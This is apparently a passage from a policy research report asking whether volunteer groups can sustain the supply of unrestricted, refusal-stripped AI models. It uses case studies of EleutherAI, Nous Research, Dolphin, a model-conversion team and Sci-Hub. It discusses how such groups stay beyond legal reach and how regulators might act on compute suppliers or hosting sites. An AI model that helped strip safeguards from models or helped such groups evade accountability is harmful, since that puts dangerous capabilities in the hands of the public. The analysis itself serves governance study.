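Other organisations supplied the computing. One EleutherAI founder already had free access to Google's AI chips through a research programme. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to provide graphics processors, and EleutherAI reported that neither side paid the other. In return, the group would thank CoreWeave "very loudly". It would also make a smaller version of the model and publish the weights, both of which it had already planned to do.

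Because EleutherAI relied on donated hardware, it also had to wait for it. By mid-2021 the group had code that could train a model as large as GPT-3, but a worldwide chip shortage left it without the hardware to do so. The following year it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

EleutherAI also had trouble keeping people. Phang and colleagues write that members who started out enthusiastic drifted away, delivered work late or never delivered it. By early 2023 two of the three founders had left to start an AI safety organisation, and two other groups of members had left to start their own. EleutherAI concluded that doing advanced research on top of a 40-hour job was "unsustainable for most contributors". It formed a non-profit institute, and more than twenty regular contributors began doing research full time. The Decoder listed Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave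 and the design company Canva among the institute's funders.

EleutherAI easily passes the two-year test overall, but only just passes it as a purely volunteer group, since about two years separate the release of the Pile from the formation of the non-profit. It also survived losing most of its founders, which would have ended many projects. Working in public probably helped, because newcomers could read old discussions and see how the work was done. Phang and colleagues describe people with little computing background becoming core contributors within weeks. A group making unrestricted models could recruit the same way, but the detailed public record it left could be used to sue or prosecute its members.

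In 2026 EleutherAI says it has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It released an open dataset in June 2025 and was still posting about its summer research programme in May 2026. It has also found new sources of computing power. According to *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum by its director, Biderman, the group shared a grant of time on the US government's largest supercomputer with a Canadian institute and a German non-profit.

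Holdings' directory entry *Eleutherai Institute* lists the institute's revenue as $2.8 million and its assets as $845,000, without stating the year. If those figures are right and the institute spends about what it takes in, its assets would last less than four months without new money.

EleutherAI is good evidence that volunteers can pretrain models and build a lasting organisation, but a poor precedent for a group that wants to remove limits. Its aim was open research, which included AI safety from the start. Its early models did not refuse requests, but only because they were base models. It is now developing safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning of open-weight models, which would make unrestricted models harder to produce.

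EleutherAI also lasted partly by moving away from its original task. Once companies were releasing large models, it had less reason to train its own, so it stopped trying to build the largest open models and turned to studying how models learn and behave.

### Nous Research

Nous Research began with aims closer to those of people who make unrestricted models. An earlier version of its mission statement committed it to supporting the "unrestricted availability and use" of open models, and in 2025 it advertised its Hermes 4 models as "unencumbered by censorship".

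Co-founder Karan Malhotra described Nous Research as a group of volunteers who met online in 2022 (Schwartz, 2025, *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*). The volunteers altered models from Meta and Mistral and released the results under the name Hermes. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) gives 2023 as the year Nous formed. Both dates could be right if the volunteers became a company in 2023, in which case the grassroots phase lasted only about a year.

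Nous Research has since raised about $160 million: around $20 million in its early rounds, $50 million in April 2025 and $90 million in October 2026. These sums are fairly reliable, since the main investor confirmed the $50 million and Nous announced the $90 million.

The valuations are less certain. An unnamed source gave Schwartz the 2025 figure of $1 billion, a "token valuation" based on cryptocurrency tokens that Nous had not yet decided whether to issue. The 2026 figure of $1.5 billion comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, and Nous gave no valuation of its own. The two figures are not good evidence that the company's value rose by half.

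Nous passes the two-year test, but mostly as a company. It paid for work that volunteers could hardly have afforded, including training Consilience 40B. It can also hire replacements when people leave. It had twenty-odd staff in April 2025, and its later job advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineer, Evals*, mentions 11 open positions.

Nous also uses AI agents for maintenance. It reports that 1,393 agents cut the main code of its own agent software by about a third in 19 hours of active work. The agents cost about $19,300 to run, while Nous estimated that people would have cost between $150,000 and $1.8 million. Nous promotes agents, so its estimate of the saving may be too high. Still, this suggests that a project with some money can now replace a lot of programming labour. A volunteer group might struggle to raise $19,300, which is nearly three times what the median successful Kickstarter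 campaign brings in.

Nous now concentrates on Hermes Agent, a program that uses AI models to carry out tasks for its user. The latest investment, from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund, will pay for a business version. Nous still trains and publishes models, but in one recent project it retrained a Chinese model to "reinforce Western values", which is a different goal from opposing all limits. A company that wants business customers has good reasons to avoid publishing a model that becomes known for helping with attacks.

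### Dolphin and Venice.ai

The Dolphin models are much closer to the kind of model that the argument about unrestricted AI concerns. One developer makes them by altering models released by companies. The first appeared in 2023 and new ones were still appearing in 2025, so Dolphin passes the test. 10a Labs counted 1,566 Hugging Face uploads by this developer, including compressed copies.

Dolphin's models power 499 of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found. That 30% share measures projects, not users. Another producer's models power only 109, but those 109 have 4,264 GitHub stars, more than a third of the total for all the applications.

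The developer has also done paid work for Venice.ai, which commissioned an uncensored Dolphin model with 24 billion parameters and reported that it refused only 2.2% of requests. The company let others use the model, and they made 73 converted copies, so the commission also added to the supply of free unrestricted models.

It is debatable whether Dolphin is still a grassroots project. Its developer was making Dolphin models before Venice ordered one, and there is no sign that Venice controls the rest of the series. But Venice initiated and paid for that model. Dolphin now looks like a small independent supplier that began as a hobby. If most of the income came from one customer, it would be hard to call the project a volunteer effort, but the developer's income is not public.

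Venice could also manage without Dolphin, because it already sells access to another unrestricted model that someone made with the automated tool that appeared in late 2025. The developer therefore needs Venice's continued interest more than Venice needs the developer.

If the developer stopped, existing applications could keep using the old models. Two hacking tools in the 10a Labs survey ran on a version of Dolphin derived from a model that Mistral released in December 2023. Their users would lose little if no new version appeared, though their model was far behind the best by 2026.

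### The conversion team

The busiest redistributor in the 10a Labs survey is a group of pseudonymous members who describe themselves as a team and show no sign of becoming a company. They were active throughout the survey, from January 2024 to March 2026, and may have started earlier. In those 26 months they published 2,905 compressed copies of unrestricted models, nearly four a day. The student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds also claims to belong to the team. Counting the student's account, the team published 40% of the copies in the survey.

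This team is the best evidence that a pseudonymous volunteer group can last. But converting models adds no new capabilities, and the team would eventually have nothing new to convert if producers stopped publishing models. It also publishes through Hugging Face, which could close its account.

One of the busier producers has lasted just as long, and has used fine-tuning to make unrestricted models since January 2024, nearly two years before the automated tool appeared. A hobbyist can therefore keep adding to the supply for at least two years without such a tool, though few do. Between 69% and 75% of producers who used fine-tuning published only one model.

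The share who published only one model was lower, at 48.7%, among people who used the automated tool, even though they had at most four and a half months to publish a second. Easier work may keep people involved for longer, or the tool may have attracted unusually keen people.

### Sci-Hub and legal pressure

Sci-Hub, a website that gives free access to research papers that publishers charge for, has faced far more legal pressure than any AI group. Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, started it in 2011. She runs it largely by herself and pays for it with donations, many of them in Bitcoin.

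In 2017 one American court ordered Sci-Hub to pay the publisher Elsevier $15 million in damages, and another ordered it to pay the American Chemical Society $4.8 million. Sci-Hub's founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, stayed outside the United States, and neither publisher appears to have collected the money. Sci-Hub lost several web addresses but moved to new ones.

A lawsuit that three publishers filed in India in December 2020 had more effect. Elbakyan agreed to stop adding papers while the court considered the case. She added more than two million in September 2021, but otherwise the collection hardly grew in the years that followed. In August 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered internet providers in India to block Sci-Hub. Its collection, by then about 88 million papers, remained available in many other countries.

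Legal pressure did much more to slow the supply of new papers to Sci-Hub than to remove old ones. Volunteers have copied the collection, so most of it would probably survive if Elbakyan quit or the site closed. Somebody else would have to rebuild the service that makes the papers easy to find, and it is unclear who would.

Sci-Hub resembles a redistributor of AI models because it copies finished work and depends on other people to produce more. It is a much weaker guide to whether a group could develop models under the same pressure. Elbakyan did not have to write the papers, whereas a group that pretrains models has to find data, experts and a great deal of computing power. A paper can also be as useful after ten years as when it first appeared, but a collection of AI models that stopped growing in 2021 would be of little use to anyone in 2026.

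Many researchers sympathise with Sci-Hub because they need papers for ordinary work and resent the prices. A site offering dangerous AI models would probably attract fewer donors and face much more determined opposition from governments.

### What the survivors have in common

The five cases differ greatly in size and income. The task lengths below are rough estimates.

| | Core group | Income | Typical task | Depends on |
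|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and collaborators | Grants and donations | Months or years | Donated and public computing |
| Nous Research | Twenty-odd staff in 2025 | About $160 million from investors | Weeks or months | Investors, released models |
| Dolphin | One developer | At least one commission | Days or weeks | Released models, a model library |
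| Conversion team | Unknown, probably a few people | None known | Hours or less | Producers, Hugging Face |
| Sci-Hub | One person | Donations | Minutes | Publishers' papers, web hosting |

The groups whose tasks take longest have paid staff, while those with short tasks manage with very few people and little money, which fits the earlier turnover calculation. EleutherAI is a partial exception. Volunteers trained its first models, but they needed donated chips and found the workload hard to sustain.

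Small groups are also more fragile. Nous can advertise for a new engineer, and EleutherAI had experienced members ready to take over from its founders, but if Dolphin's developer stopped, the series would probably end. This would barely reduce the supply of unrestricted models, because users could switch to another producer's. Other people could also take over the conversion team's work, though perhaps not as quickly.

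None of the five groups is self-sufficient. EleutherAI comes closest because it has made its own datasets, training software and models, though it used other people's computers. Dolphin and the conversion team rely on companies to release new models, which they get directly or through other producers, and on a few websites to distribute the results. They would struggle much sooner than EleutherAI if their suppliers stopped.

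### Does lasting mean becoming an organisation?

The examples of EleutherAI and Nous suggest that volunteer groups last only by turning into identifiable organisations. Such organisations have bank accounts, addresses and directors, so the law can reach them. If this were generally true, governments would have little to fear from anonymous communities, because any group that lasted long enough to be dangerous would also be easy to find.

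The conversion team and the hobbyist who has been altering models since January 2024 are clear counterexamples. Neither needs to employ anyone or sign a contract for computing, so they have little reason to register a company. Dolphin's developer found a paying customer, but only after the series had attracted users.

The idea is more convincing for groups that pretrain models, because they need large amounts of computing for months and whoever supplies it will usually want to know who is responsible. EleutherAI operated for two and a half years without registering, but its suppliers, CoreWeave and Google, knew who they were dealing with. A secret group would have to find a supplier that didn't ask who was responsible, or buy its own chips, which it could afford only for a fairly small model.

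People can be identified and still be beyond the reach of the law. The woman who runs Sci-Hub is publicly known, but American courts could not make her pay damages or close the site. A group based in a country that tolerated its work might be just as hard to stop. A court could also disrupt the conversion team's work without identifying its members, by ordering Hugging Face to remove their account. They could publish elsewhere, but they would lose the site where most of their users look.

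Acting against a group's suppliers rather than the group itself works best when the group is pretraining a model, because pretraining depends on a few large suppliers of computing. It works least well against someone who alters a model already on their own computer.

### The groups that did not last

These cases are well known because they lasted, so they can't show why they lasted. The redistributor whose 936 copies later disappeared from Hugging Face would have looked like another successful volunteer effort in March 2026.

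The groups that lasted can't show by themselves whether registering as an organisation helps, because that also depends on how many of the failed groups had registered. Suppose that 100 volunteer groups start, ten last, and four of those ten have registered. If only ten of the original 100 had registered, 40% of the registered groups would have lasted compared with about 7% of the others, and it would be a good guess that registering helps. If 40 had registered, 10% of each kind would have lasted and registering would have made no difference.

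Even complete data on failed groups could make registration seem more helpful than it is, because a group has to survive for a while before it can register. EleutherAI took two and a half years to register, and a group that collapsed after six months never had the chance. Registered groups would therefore tend to last longer even if registration did nothing for them. The same problem applies to funding, since investors and donors prefer groups that have already succeeded.

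Donated computing and a well-known sponsor are not enough to make a group last. BigScience had both and ended, as planned, once its model was finished.

A better study would start by listing groups as they formed, such as every volunteer project that announced plans for an open model in 2023. Researchers would record each group's size, income, suppliers and legal status every few months, and compare groups of the same age. They would also have to follow the members and their work after a group closed, because a developer who leaves a failed project and publishes models alone still adds to the supply of unrestricted models.
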